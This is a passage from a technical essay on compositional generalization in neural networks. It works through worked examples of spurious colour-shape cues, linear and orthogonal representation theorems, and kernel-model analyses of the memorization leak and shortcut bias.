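A green circle, at $(1, -2)$, therefore gets a minus. A red square, at $(-1, 2)$, scores $+0.6$ and gets a plus. The readout sorts all four cells by colour, even though the encoder keeps the two cues perfectly separate. This happens because the points are further apart in colour than in shape. The boundary that uses only shape lies at a distance of 1 from the training points, while the readout's boundary lies at $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

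Now add a single green circle with the label plus. The readout must satisfy both $w_1 + 2w_2 \geq 1$ and $w_1 - 2w_2 \geq 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \geq 1$, so the shortest solution is $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores colour. It gives the red square a score of $-1$, which is correct, although the training data still contain no red square. (Allowing the readout an added constant changes nothing, because the best constant is zero both times.)

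The factor of 2 was arbitrary. With $z = (s, kb)$ and the original two training points, a green circle scores $(1 - k^2)/(1 + k^2)$, which is negative when $k$ is above 1 and positive when $k$ is below 1. At $k = 1/2$, the readout classifies all four cells correctly without training on a counterexample. The encoder separates shape from colour equally well in every case, so the difference comes entirely from scale, which here represents whatever makes a cue easy to learn.

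Separation isn't necessary either. Take $z = (s + 2b,\; s - 2b)$, in which both coordinates mix shape and colour. The readout $(1/2, 1/2)$ averages them, which cancels the colour and leaves a score of exactly $s$. The maximum-margin rule finds this readout from the same three training pictures. The representation determines whether some linear readout can ignore colour, but whether the trained readout does so depends on the data and the training.

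Experiments with networks support this. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang et al., 2025) found that disentangled factors in an abstract internal representation were not sufficient for compositional generalization. The models generalized robustly if they could represent the factors directly in their output space. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) studied linear networks whose inputs combined a compositional part with components that do not break down into shared parts. The compositional part alone would have supported generalization, but training gave the networks no reason to rely only on it, and they failed on the test items.

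Splitting the output has a similar limitation. *Reachability Is Not Generalization* (2026) used three video datasets of people assembling things to test models that predict an action's verb and noun separately. Such a model can name a combination absent from its training data because it only has to output a familiar verb and a familiar noun, but the paper found that the models often got new combinations wrong. Their accuracy on these combinations depended heavily on how well the training data covered each verb and noun, and on the imbalance between the two vocabularies. Training the two predictions together entangled them, which made the failures worse.

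### What a diagonal dataset cannot settle

The extra green circle repaired the readout because it contained information that the diagonal pictures lacked. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that every method needs such information (see the first section). On the 3 by 3 grid, the shape and colour labels agree in the three diagonal cells and disagree in the other six. A learner trained only on the diagonal receives the same training set whether the user wants it to classify shape or colour, so it produces the same classifier. In each of the other six cells, that classifier can be right for at most one of the two tasks. Its two accuracies on those cells therefore add up to at most 100%, so the lower one is at most 50%. Even with all three diagonal cells correct, the lower accuracy over the evenly filled grid is at most 6/9, or 67%.

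The limit applies to every learner, including one with a perfectly compositional representation. If all 729 rules that fit the diagonal were equally likely to be the intended one, every learner would average one in three correct on the empty cells, and choosing at random would not improve that average. Real learners do better only because the strange rules seldom matter in practice, but setting those rules aside still leaves both shape and colour as possible rules.

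Mucsányi and colleagues note that conference papers often claim to have solved the diagonal case but usually rely on hidden information about the intended task. For example, researchers may have tuned their method's settings on the test set, which leaks such information into training. Bahng and colleagues supplied it openly in a toy experiment. Each input was a pair of numbers, one for the bias and one for the signal, and the two were perfectly aligned in training. The researchers told the method which number was the bias, and trained a network to be statistically independent of other networks that received only that number. It reached 89% on test data without the alignment, while an ordinary network reached 55%.

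The textbook describes two ways to supply the missing information. The first is to add a few unbiased samples, meaning pictures from off the diagonal, with labels for both the task and the bias cue. The pictures show the right answer when the cues disagree, and the bias labels identify which cue to avoid. These pictures need not come from the setting where people will use the network, but the problem gets harder as their share falls and is unsolvable without them. Bias labels are sometimes easy to get. Bahng and colleagues mention job applications, where the records already contain the applicants' gender. But nobody can list all the possible textures of an object, let alone label them.

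The second way is access to the target distribution. In domain adaptation, developers get labelled samples from the setting of use. In test-time training, they keep adapting the network as that setting changes. The labels are essential. Unlabelled pictures from all nine cells would show that each shape can occur with each colour in use, but the pictures would be the same for a shape task and a colour task, so the counting argument would still apply. Mucsányi and colleagues concede that either kind of help makes the problem less exciting than true generalization.

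Knowing which domain each picture came from is not enough. If the domains are the colours, the domain labels on diagonal data repeat the class labels. Training on several environments can also fail to help when the spurious cue predicts the label in all of them. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) constructs a case with one invariant coordinate and one spurious coordinate, which is $\pm 1$ in the first environment and $\pm 0.5$ in the second. The sign of the spurious coordinate matches the label in both environments. The resulting predictor relies on this coordinate, and it is wrong every time in a third environment where the sign is reversed.

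### How much dependence is harmless

No trained network will ignore colour exactly, so it would help to know how much accuracy a small dependence can cost. Information theory provides a bound. Suppose that, once the shape is known, the prediction shares $\varepsilon$ bits of information with the colour over the training distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that turns shared information into a difference between probabilities, the error rate in a cell then differs from the average for its row by at most

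$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\varepsilon} \approx 0.59\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

averaged over the training pictures. Suppose also that the shape frequencies stay fixed and that no cell becomes more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training. The total error then changes by at most $0.59\,C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The bound weakens as $C$ grows. In one version of the coloured-digit dataset of Bahng and colleagues, 99% of digits appear on their own colour, and the other nine colours share the rest equally. Each of those nine colours accounts for about 0.11% of a digit's training pictures but 10% of its pictures in a test set with evenly distributed colours, so $C$ is 90. To guarantee a change of less than ten percentage points, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about four millionths of a bit. This is a worst case, and real networks may do far better. But on a strictly diagonal dataset,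 $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

*The Spurious Composition Problem* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It defines Conditional Compositional Independence (CCI) as a measure of how much the learned representation of one component leaks information about the components that occur with it. The composition gap is the loss from new combinations of components. According to the abstract, zero leakage is necessary for a zero gap, and a leakage of $\varepsilon$ implies a gap of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The two are thus equivalent, up to constants that limit how sharply a function's output can change with its input. The paper also states that ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training set, violates the condition on any realistic compositional data.

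The argument from Pinsker's inequality would lead one to expect the square root. But two small cases show that the equivalence can't hold for all networks and datasets. In the first, the code for shape contains both $s$ and $b$, and the readout uses only $s$. The code leaks the colour completely, yet the predictions are right in every cell, so zero leakage is not necessary unless the theorem restricts the readout or requires success from every possible readout. The second case is the encoder from the previous section that puts colour in the shape code. Its measured leakage is zero on strictly diagonal data, yet the network fails in all six empty cells. Sufficiency therefore requires either measuring the leakage on other data or assuming that the training data cover more of the grid. The headline "necessary and sufficient" is too broad as stated, but the result may well be correct with conditions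 like these.

Karuturi and colleagues turn the measure into a training method, CCI-Train, which estimates the leakage during training and penalizes it. They also prove that learning under this constraint reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of basic elements. This factor is plausible because a grid with $n$ values per concept has $n^2$ cells but only $n$ rows to learn. They report that CCI-Train was 30 to 46 percentage points more accurate than the strongest competing method on four benchmarks: SCAN, which tests translating commands into sequences of actions; COGS, which tests translating sentences into logical formulas; CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relations; and a controlled benchmark of their own.

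Such gains would be impressive, but they would be evidence that penalizing leakage helps on these benchmarks, not that zero leakage is necessary. None of the benchmarks consists of photographs with spurious backgrounds. The COGS scores also combine different kinds of problems. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) compares an easy COGS task with one that no current model could do. The training data support the right answer to the easy task well, but they leave the hard task's target ambiguous or even contradict it. A large gain on a task like the hard one would raise the question of where the missing information came from. The paper argues that pretraining on other text can legitimately supply it. The paper by Karuturi and colleagues is on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, but it is probably a workshop paper,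 which usually means lighter review. The community-made dataset *icml 2026* on Hugging Face links to the poster pages of main-conference papers, and this paper's page is not among them.

*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?*, another abstract on the ICML site, proposes a more modest bound on test error. The bound includes a penalty for information shared between the code for the basic elements and the code for the relations among them. A model built to separate the two reached 99.2% accuracy on one SCAN test after four supporting examples, against 38.3% for an ordinary recurrent network. The correlation between separation and accuracy was about 0.9 across four ways of splitting the data, but with only four points, two unrelated quantities would correlate that strongly about one time in ten.

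### When the parts are the wrong ones

The proof covers only the cue labelled $b$. Suppose all the training circles are small and all the squares are large. An encoder that separates shape from colour may well store size together with outline, and a readout from that code can then sort by size. In the proof, $s$ now stands for both outline and size, so introducing large circles changes $q(s)$, which violates the second assumption. Mucsányi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the data rule out colour as the task but leave both shape and size possible. Developers can split the shape code again, but the $(s, 2b)$ calculation then applies with size in place of colour, and they need pictures that break the correlation between outline and size.

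It often isn't clear where to split an input into core and spurious features. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) calls some of an input's features core and defines the rest as spurious. For an animal in front of a landscape, someone could make this split by dividing the pixels into foreground and background. The shape and colour of a red circle can't be separated this way, because the same pixels carry both.

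The sentence task from the first section is even worse. Its bias cue, the shared words, is a function of its task cue, the sentences, so it isn't clear what treating the two independently would mean. A classifier that checks only for shared words depends only on the sentences, so it meets the premise of the proof. But the proof doesn't protect it, because the correlation between shared words and the label can change only if the data contain different sentences, and that changes $q(s)$.

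In some tasks, the parts interact. If only red circles belong in class A, a classifier that ignores colour can't be right. A related difficulty arises when a picture contains several objects. Separate lists of shapes (circle, square) and colours (red, green) describe a red circle beside a green square and a green circle beside a red square equally well. Matching each colour to its object is called the binding problem. Vegner and colleagues recount an argument by Greff and colleagues (2020) that current networks fall short of human compositional generalization because they can't solve this problem. Representing the concepts separately doesn't solve it unless the representation also records which colour belongs to which shape.

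A model can still generalize when concepts interact, but it needs more data. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) models an image as the product of a hierarchy of hidden variables, each with a few direct inputs. It proves that a model can handle a new combination if, for every hidden variable, the values of its inputs have already occurred together in some training example. For instance, a model can reuse part of what it learned from "chicken eating rice" for "peacock eating rice". The condition is easier to meet when each variable has fewer inputs. Three concepts with ten values each give 1,000 combinations. If every hidden variable depends on a single concept, ten well-chosen examples meet the condition. If some depend on two concepts, 100 can be enough, and if one depends on all three, all 1,000 are needed. However, the ten examples form a diagonal dataset, so a learner would also have to know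 which variable depends on which concept.

Context can help predict the label even when the label depends on only one part. In the example of the two hands, the left hand is irrelevant as long as the right hand is in view. But if a sleeve covers the right hand, the fork in the left hand is the best evidence available, and a network that treats the hands independently cannot use it. In the Gaussian example, ignoring context lowered accuracy by one percentage point when the noise was mild, and the drop grows as the view of the part gets worse.

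## The geometry of a representation that can recombine its parts

A readout fitted on a few cells of the concept grid can work on the rest only if the encoder puts them in predictable places. The simplest way to do this is to represent a picture as the sum of fixed vectors, one for each of its concept values.

### Representations that add up

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define this property for $k$ concepts. Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ be a combination of concept values and $z(c)$ its representation. The representations have a linear factorization if there is a vector $u_{i,v}$ for each value $v$ of each concept $i$ such that, for every combination,

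$$z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i, c_i}.$$

On the grid, a green circle would be at $u_{\text{circle}} + u_{\text{green}}$. Six concepts with ten values each give a million combinations, but 60 vectors are enough to build all of them. Trager and colleagues also prove that the sums span at most $1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$ dimensions, where $n_i$ is the number of values of concept $i$. The bound is 55 dimensions in this example, so a million arbitrary vectors in a larger space would almost never have this form.

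The 60 vectors are not unique. Adding some vector to every shape and subtracting it from every colour leaves all the sums unchanged, so $u_{\text{green}}$ means nothing by itself. Differences such as $u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{green}}$ do have a meaning, because they say how far a picture moves when its colour changes. Under linear factorization that movement is the same for every shape. Any 2 by 2 block of the grid is therefore a parallelogram (possibly a flattened one), and three of its cells determine the fourth:

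$$z(\text{red square}) = z(\text{red circle}) + z(\text{blue square}) - z(\text{blue circle}).$$

If the blue circle is at $(0, 0)$, the red circle at $(2, 0)$ and the blue square at $(1, 1)$, the red square must be at $(3, 1)$.

A disentangled representation, with each concept in its own coordinates, always has a linear factorization. The converse is false, because linear factorization doesn't depend on where the coordinate axes lie. For example, the representation $(s + 2b,\; s - 2b)$ from the previous section mixes shape and colour in both coordinates, but is the sum of a shape part $(s, s)$ and a colour part $(2b, -2b)$.

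We also have reason to expect sums in some existing models. CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and captions in a single space, scores a match by the inner product of the two vectors, which acts as a log-probability. Trager and colleagues prove that in such a model the captions' representations have a linear factorization exactly when the concepts are conditionally independent given the picture, provided the picture vectors span the whole space. The sums arise because independent probabilities multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. The phrase "green house" is a likely exception, since it can suggest a greenhouse, which neither word suggests alone.

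### Two ways to get the fourth cell wrong

A linear readout can classify every cell correctly without any such structure. Suppose the red circle is at $(1, 1)$, the blue circle at $(-1, 1)$, the blue square at $(-1, -1)$ and the red square at $(5, -1)$. The sign of the first coordinate gives the colour and the sign of the second gives the shape. But the four points don't form a parallelogram, which matters once a cell is missing from training.

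A maximum-margin readout puts its boundary halfway along the shortest segment between the two classes, where each class includes the points between its training pictures. If training omits the red circle, the shortest segment runs from the red square at $(5, -1)$ to the blue square at $(-1, -1)$. The boundary is then at $x = 2$, so the red circle, at $x = 1$, is classified as blue. A good readout exists, but training on these three cells doesn't find it.

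A linear factorization is not enough either. The parallelogram with corners $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$ has one, and the rule "red if $x - y > 1$" gives the correct colour at every corner. If the red circle at $(2, 0)$ is missing from training, the only red picture left is the red square at $(3, 1)$. The closest blue point is the blue square at $(1, 1)$, so the boundary lies halfway between them, at $x = 2$, and passes through the red circle.

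The boundary depends on which cell is missing because changing a circle into a square moves the picture by $(1, 1)$, partly in the direction of the colour difference, $(2, 0)$. Moving the squares to $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ makes the two differences orthogonal, and the boundary is then the same whichever cell is missing.

| Cell missing from training | Colour boundary, squares at (1,1) and (3,1) | Missing cell | Colour boundary, squares at (0,1) and (2,1) |
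|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | $x = 2$ | on the boundary | $x = 1$ |
| blue square | $x = 1$ | on the boundary | $x = 1$ |
| red square | $x - y = 1$ | correct | $x = 1$ |
| blue circle | $x - y = 1$ | correct | $x = 1$ |

In the orthogonal arrangement, the colour boundary would stay at $x = 1$ even if the squares were a hundred units above the circles. The scale of a cue makes no difference here, although it determined the outcome on the diagonal data of the previous section.

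### The necessity theorem

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, no other geometry will do. They keep the encoder fixed and train one linear readout per concept on part of the grid. A rule specifies which sets of cells count as valid training sets, and they make three demands:

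1. **Divisibility.** For every combination of concept values, some region of the representation space must give exactly those predictions. This concerns only capacity, since the right pictures need not land in the right regions.
2. **Transferability.** A readout trained on any valid set must be correct on the whole grid.
3. **Stability.** Readouts trained on different valid sets must assign the same probabilities to the same picture.

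Transferability implies divisibility, so the second and third demands are enough. The theorem covers concepts with two values each, under two rules for valid sets. Under the first rule, a valid set is any $2^{k-1} + 1$ cells, just over half the grid. Under the second, it is one cell and its $k$ neighbours, which each differ from it in a single concept. With 20 concepts the grid has 1,048,576 cells, and a valid set has 524,289 under the first rule but only 21 under the second. With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four cells.

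Training uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the readout for giving the correct label a low probability. If a linear readout can separate the classes, this procedure is known to turn it towards the maximum-margin solution. Uselis and colleagues prove that if all three demands hold under either rule, the representations have a linear factorization and the difference vectors of different concepts are orthogonal:

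$$(u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

The 2 by 2 grid is enough to follow the proof. Stability means that the colour boundary stays in the same place whichever cell is missing. When the red square is missing, the red circle is the only red picture, so it is as far from the boundary as the nearer blue picture. When the red circle is missing, the same is true of the red square. The two red pictures are therefore equally far from the boundary. Leaving out each blue picture in turn shows that the blue ones are at this distance too, so changing an object's shape doesn't change its colour score. By the same argument, changing its colour doesn't change its shape score.

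The next step is to find where the shortest segments end. Write $z_{rc}$ for the red circle, $z_{bs}$ for the blue square, and so on. Without the red square, the segment starts at some point $z_{bc} + \lambda(z_{bs} - z_{bc})$ between the two blue pictures and ends at the red circle. Without the blue square, it starts at the blue circle and ends at some point $z_{rc} + \gamma(z_{rs} - z_{rc})$ between the two red ones. Both segments cross the same boundary at right angles and have the same length, so they are the same vector. Setting them equal gives

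$$\lambda(z_{bs} - z_{bc}) + \gamma(z_{rs} - z_{rc}) = 0.$$

Each bracket turns a circle into a square, so each changes the shape score by the same nonzero amount. This means $\lambda + \gamma = 0$, and neither number can be negative, so both are zero. The shortest segment therefore joins the blue circle to the red circle. If we leave out the circles instead, we find that it also joins the blue square to the red square. So changing blue to red is the same movement for both shapes, which is linear factorization. That movement is perpendicular to the colour boundary, while a change of shape is parallel to it, so the two movements are orthogonal.

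Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If two-valued concepts have a linear factorization with orthogonal differences, gradient descent produces the same correct readout from every valid set. The proof requires only one matched pair per concept, which is two training pictures that differ only in that concept. Because the differences are orthogonal, such a pair is the closest two points of opposite classes, so it determines the boundary. Any set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ cells contains a matched pair for each concept, because the grid divides into only $2^{k-1}$ such pairs per concept. A diagonal dataset contains no matched pairs. In the previous section, the green circle repaired the readout because it formed a matched pair with the green square, differing only in shape.

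### How many dimensions the parts need

Divisibility alone sets a minimum size for the representation. A linear readout for a two-valued concept cuts the space with one flat boundary, and $k$ concepts need $2^k$ regions. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ boundaries create at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d < k$. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, for example, but three concepts need eight. Uselis and colleagues conclude that $d \geq k$, however many values each concept has, since a concept with more values contains a two-valued one.

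A picture's representation can reach this bound by listing the numbers of its concept values, $z = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$. The score for value $j$ of concept $i$ can then be $2j c_i - j^2$, which is linear in $z$ and highest at $j = c_i$, so the six concepts with ten values each fit into six dimensions. If every score must take one fixed value for a match and another for a mismatch, the minimum number of dimensions rises to $1 + k(n-1)$ for $n$ values per concept, or 55 here.

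One widely used version of CLIP represents a picture by 512 numbers, which is more than enough for shape, colour and size. But if each of a thousand kinds of object could be present or absent independently of the others, linear readouts would get some combinations wrong, no matter how the model was trained.

### Two combinations per value, and which two

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, study how much training data is needed when two concepts have $n$ values each. They prove that under linear factorization, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to construct a linear readout that is correct for all $n^2$ combinations. They assume that the $2n$ concept vectors span $2n - 1$ dimensions, so that shape and colour are represented along different directions. With 100 values per concept, 200 of the 10,000 combinations would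 be enough.

The proof averages the representations in each training cell, which gives one equation of the form $u_{\text{shape}} + u_{\text{colour}} = z$ per cell, and solves the equations for the parts. The training cells form a ring, in which value $i$ of the first concept appears with values $i$ and $i + 1$ of the second, and the last value wraps round to the first. The result fails for some other sets of cells that also have two combinations per value. The table compares the ring on a 4 by 4 grid with two separate 2 by 2 blocks.

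| | red | green | blue | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | both | both | – | – |
| triangle | blocks only | both | ring only | – |
| square | – | – | both | both |
| star | ring only | – | blocks only | both |

Each pattern has eight cells and shows every value twice, and they differ only in where one triangle and one star go. In the block pattern, circles and triangles are always red or green, and squares and stars are always blue or yellow. Suppose we add some vector $t$ to the circle and triangle vectors and subtract it from the red and green ones. None of the training cells changes, but the predicted position of a blue circle moves by $t$. The training data don't reveal how much of the difference between the blocks is due to shape and how much to colour. The ring leaves only the harmless ambiguity of one shift for the whole grid. (The paper says that its $2n$ equations have full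 rank. The rank is actually $2n - 1$ because of that shift, but this doesn't affect the result.)

Membership of a block thus becomes a spurious cue, and a readout can follow it. In another original calculation, each shape and each colour has its own coordinate. A picture has a 1 in the coordinate of its shape, a 2 in that of its colour and zeros elsewhere. Circles and triangles belong to class A, squares and stars to class B. The maximum-margin readout trained on the blocks gives the class A shapes a weight of $1/5$ and their colours, red and green, a weight of $2/5$, with the opposite signs for class B. A blue circle scores

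$$\tfrac{1}{5} - 2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{5} = -0.6,$$

so it lands in class B, and the other seven missing cells are wrong too. Trained on the ring, the readout gives the shapes weights of $\pm 1$ and the colours zero, and all 16 cells are right. There, red appears with both circles and stars, which belong to different classes, so it predicts neither.

The problem is harder to see in a less lopsided task. If the readout gives each of the four shapes its own score, it classifies the missing cells correctly even after training on the blocks, because it already has to use shape to distinguish circles from triangles. But the correct score for a blue circle is then highest by a margin of only 0.2, compared with at least 1 for the training cells, and the blue circle's margin shrinks towards zero as the colour signal grows.

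The parts can be solved for only if the training cells are connected, meaning that one can get from any of them to any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only on training cells. Every value must also appear. A set that meets both conditions needs at least $2n - 1$ cells, or seven on this grid, and one full row plus one full column is enough. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same count for a related model of how concepts produce pictures. A weaker condition, which *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) calls compositional support, requires only that every value in the test data also appear in training. The two blocks and a strictly diagonal dataset both satisfy it.

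Connection guarantees that the parts can be found, but ordinary training may not find them. Adding a blue circle to the two blocks connects them, so the equations determine every cell. But in the class A and B task, the maximum-margin readout trained on those nine cells gives six of the remaining seven a score of exactly zero. With a slightly stronger colour signal, it would get all six wrong. This happens even though the representation has a linear factorization with orthogonal differences, so the guarantee for two-valued concepts does not extend to groups of values. Uselis and colleagues (2026) likewise note that with more than two values, gradient descent doesn't necessarily produce readouts that meet their requirements, even though such readouts can be constructed.

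### What the theorem assumes

The word "requires" in the title of the 2026 paper depends heavily on stability. If the squares in the parallelogram are at $(0.5, 1)$ and $(2.5, 1)$, so that they lean half as far, the colour readout is right about whichever of the four cells is missing from training, although the differences are not orthogonal. The boundaries still move from one training set to another, which violates stability but causes no errors on these four points. A network that trains once on one dataset can also generalize without meeting the theorem's conditions. Even with the squares at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$, the readout trained without the red square is right in all four cells. Orthogonality is necessary for a system that must give identical answers after training on any valid set, but few users need identical answers. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization and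 leave an approximate version to future work.

Stability matters in practice because, without it, points can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary even when every prediction is correct, and a slight change to the picture or the training set could then flip the answer. Approximate stability would probably require approximate orthogonality, but the theorem doesn't establish how much deviation is safe.

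The proof covers only concepts with two values, but most properties in photographs have many. Uselis and colleagues test existing models against the natural extension, in which the difference between any two values of one concept is orthogonal to the difference between any two values of another. This is a sensible standard, but they haven't proved that a successful model must meet it.

The theorem requires a linear readout, but it also covers networks with several nonlinear layers before a final linear one. Those layers count as part of the encoder, and the theorem applies to the final layer's inputs. The restriction is useful because a sufficiently flexible readout could memorize the grid from almost any representation that keeps the cells distinct, so its success would not show how the cells are arranged. The theorem doesn't constrain earlier layers, so a failure to find linear factorization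 there is not evidence that a network can't recombine concepts.

The theory also describes each picture by a single list of concept values, with no relations between objects, so it doesn't address the binding problem from the previous section. Under perfect linear factorization over shapes and colours, a picture of two objects would have the same representation if the objects swapped colours, because the sum would contain the same vectors. Separate concepts for "colour of the left object" and "colour of the right object" would avoid this, but they would require more dimensions and an encoder that can tell which object is which. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their concept lists don't capture how attributes attach to objects, and argue that a model must at least be able to recognize the attributes.

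The theorem's least realistic assumption is probably that the encoder is fixed. The representations of all the cells are given in advance, and only the readout is retrained on different parts of the grid. In practice, developers usually train the encoder too, often on the same incomplete data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an encoder trained only on red circles and green squares will put a green circle at the fourth corner of the parallelogram, or that an encoder that already does so will still do so after further training.

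## How training can undo a compositional representation

A network can receive an object's shape and colour as separate numbers and still get a new combination wrong, because its later layers can mix the two again or memorize whole combinations. The necessity theorem, which assumes a fixed encoder, doesn't cover this.

### Models that add up what they have seen

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, work out what happens in kernel models. A kernel model applies a fixed transformation $\phi$ to each input and trains only a linear readout of the result. Its predictions depend on $\phi$ only through the similarities $K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, and each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples $x_i$:

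$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i).$$

Training sets the weights $a_i$. Very wide networks, and networks that start with large weights, behave approximately like kernel models because their internal representations barely change during training.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. On the grid, it is $\kappa_0$ for two pictures with nothing in common, $\kappa_1$ if they share a shape or a colour, and $\kappa_2$ if they share both. Separate codes for shape and colour can have this property, and it survives any number of infinitely wide layers with random weights. No training picture shares both parts with a new combination of shape $s$ and colour $c$, so its score is

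$$f(s, c) = \kappa_0 \sum_i a_i + (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)\Big(\sum_{i:\, s_i = s} a_i + \sum_{i:\, c_i = c} a_i\Big).$$

The model's score for a picture is a constant plus one number for the shape and one for the colour. A training picture also gets a term for its exact combination, so the model can fit any training labels. New combinations don't get this term. With three or more parts, the sum can also include terms for pairs of values that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

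Sorting the grid by shape needs only one number per shape, so a kernel model can do it in principle. But some tasks have no additive solution. In transitive equivalence, the model sees pairs of items and has to say whether they belong to the same hidden group. If it learns that A equals B and B equals C, it should infer that A equals C. Suppose A and C are in one group and D and F in another, and training contains none of the four pairs below. A correct model needs positive scores for (A, C) and (D, F) and negative scores for (A, F) and (D, C). If each score is a sum $f_1 + f_2$, however, both pairs of scores add up to

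$$f_1(A) + f_1(D) + f_2(C) + f_2(F),$$

which would have to be positive and negative at once. Transitive ordering looks similar but is solvable. A model that gives every item a rank and subtracts one rank from the other will infer that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C.

### The memorization leak

Even when an additive solution exists, training may find only part of it. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's main example, each input contains two symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum of the values. The training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol has a value from a chosen set of $p$ values. If that set is just {0}, the model sees one full row and one full column of the table, 17 of its 81 cells. That is enough to work out every symbol's value, but the trained model underestimates every new sum by the same factor:

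$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p - 2)S}.$$

The salience $S$ of a single part is the share of the representation that encodes this part on its own. The two parts have a share of $S$ each, and the remaining $1 - 2S$ encodes exact pairs. $S$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the representation doesn't encode exact pairs at all. With $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, $m$ is 0.67, so the model predicts 3.3 for a pair whose true sum is 5. With three full rows and columns, $m$ rises to 0.86 and the prediction to 4.3.

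The formula follows from how gradient descent chooses among readouts. If it starts from zero, it finds the one with the smallest squared weights that fits the data. Consider a symbol with value $v$ that appears in $p$ training pairs. If the units for the symbol itself contribute $a$, the units for each exact pair have to supply the remaining $v - a$. (The contributions of its partners cancel out, because their values average zero.) The squared weights needed are

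$$\frac{a^2}{S} + \frac{p\,(v - a)^2}{1 - 2S},$$

which is smallest at $a = mv$. The readout spreads the work over all the units that can help, but the units for exact pairs contribute nothing to new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorization leak. It shrinks as $p$ grows because the symbol's own units serve all $p$ pairs, while each exact pair needs its own.

Adding layers makes this problem worse. In networks with random weights and the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the share for exact combinations approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, so the network becomes more like a lookup table.

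In classification, the leak reduces the margin before it causes errors. Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has three training cells and the label is the shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula gives the fourth cell a margin of $2S^2/(1 - 2S^2)$, assuming zero similarity between pictures with nothing in common. The margin is 1 at $S = 0.5$, the same as for the training cells, but only 0.47 at $S = 0.4$. The prediction is still correct, but noise in the picture could change it more easily.

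Memorizing is also useful, because most rules have exceptions. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) study a ranking of nine items with one exception, in which item 6 beats item 4 even though 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6. No set of ranks can represent this loop. A purely additive model therefore ranks the other items correctly but cannot learn the exception, while a pure lookup table learns the exception but cannot generalize. Models that combine the two can do both. However, if exact pairs take up too much of the representation, or if training penalizes large weights too strongly, the model wrongly predicts that item 7 beats item 3. Cheng and Lippl found similar errors when they fine-tuned language models of one to four billion parameters on such rankings. Accuracy was mostly above chance for comparisons among items on the same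 side of the loop, but sometimes below 50% for comparisons across it.

### A shortcut made by missing combinations

The other failure Lippl and Stachenfeld describe is a shortcut bias, which they demonstrate on inputs made up of a context cue and two features. The cue indicates which feature to use, and each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The test pairs are ones in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. There are nine such pairs, and the versions of the task differ in how many of them are left out of training.

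| Version | Feature pairs missing from training | Share of training labels that context alone predicts | Image networks on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardest | 9 of 36 | 18/27, or 2/3 | below chance |
| middle | 4 of 36 | 18/32, or 9/16 | above chance |
| easiest | 1 of 36 | 18/35, or about 0.51 | above chance |

Over all 36 pairs, the context does not predict the category. In the hardest version, removing nine pairs creates a spurious correlation between them. The first feature indicates category 1 in 18 of the 27 remaining pairs, so "category 1" is usually the right answer when the first feature counts, and "category 2" is usually right when the second one does. A model can learn this rule and memorize the exceptions, but it will then be wrong on every missing pair.

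The correct solution combines the context with the relevant feature. Both combinations occur in training, so the solution is additive in the extended sense. In the hardest version, kernel models found it only if their representation encoded pairs of parts strongly enough relative to single parts. Each model got either all the missing cases right or none, depending on choices such as depth and activation function. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity could explain why studies disagree about whether disentangled representations are useful.

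### How far the theory carries over to image networks

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the symbols with images. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits from MNIST, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image category stood for one value, and they shuffled this assignment in each of ten runs.

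On the addition task, the average predictions for new combinations were again too small by a roughly constant factor. The factor moved closer to 1 when training included more rows and columns, as the formula predicts, and also when the two images were further apart. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels, so images that lie close together or overlap produce a representation with more weight on exact pairs. Distance had a much weaker effect in the vision transformers. On the context task, all three architectures behaved as the table shows.

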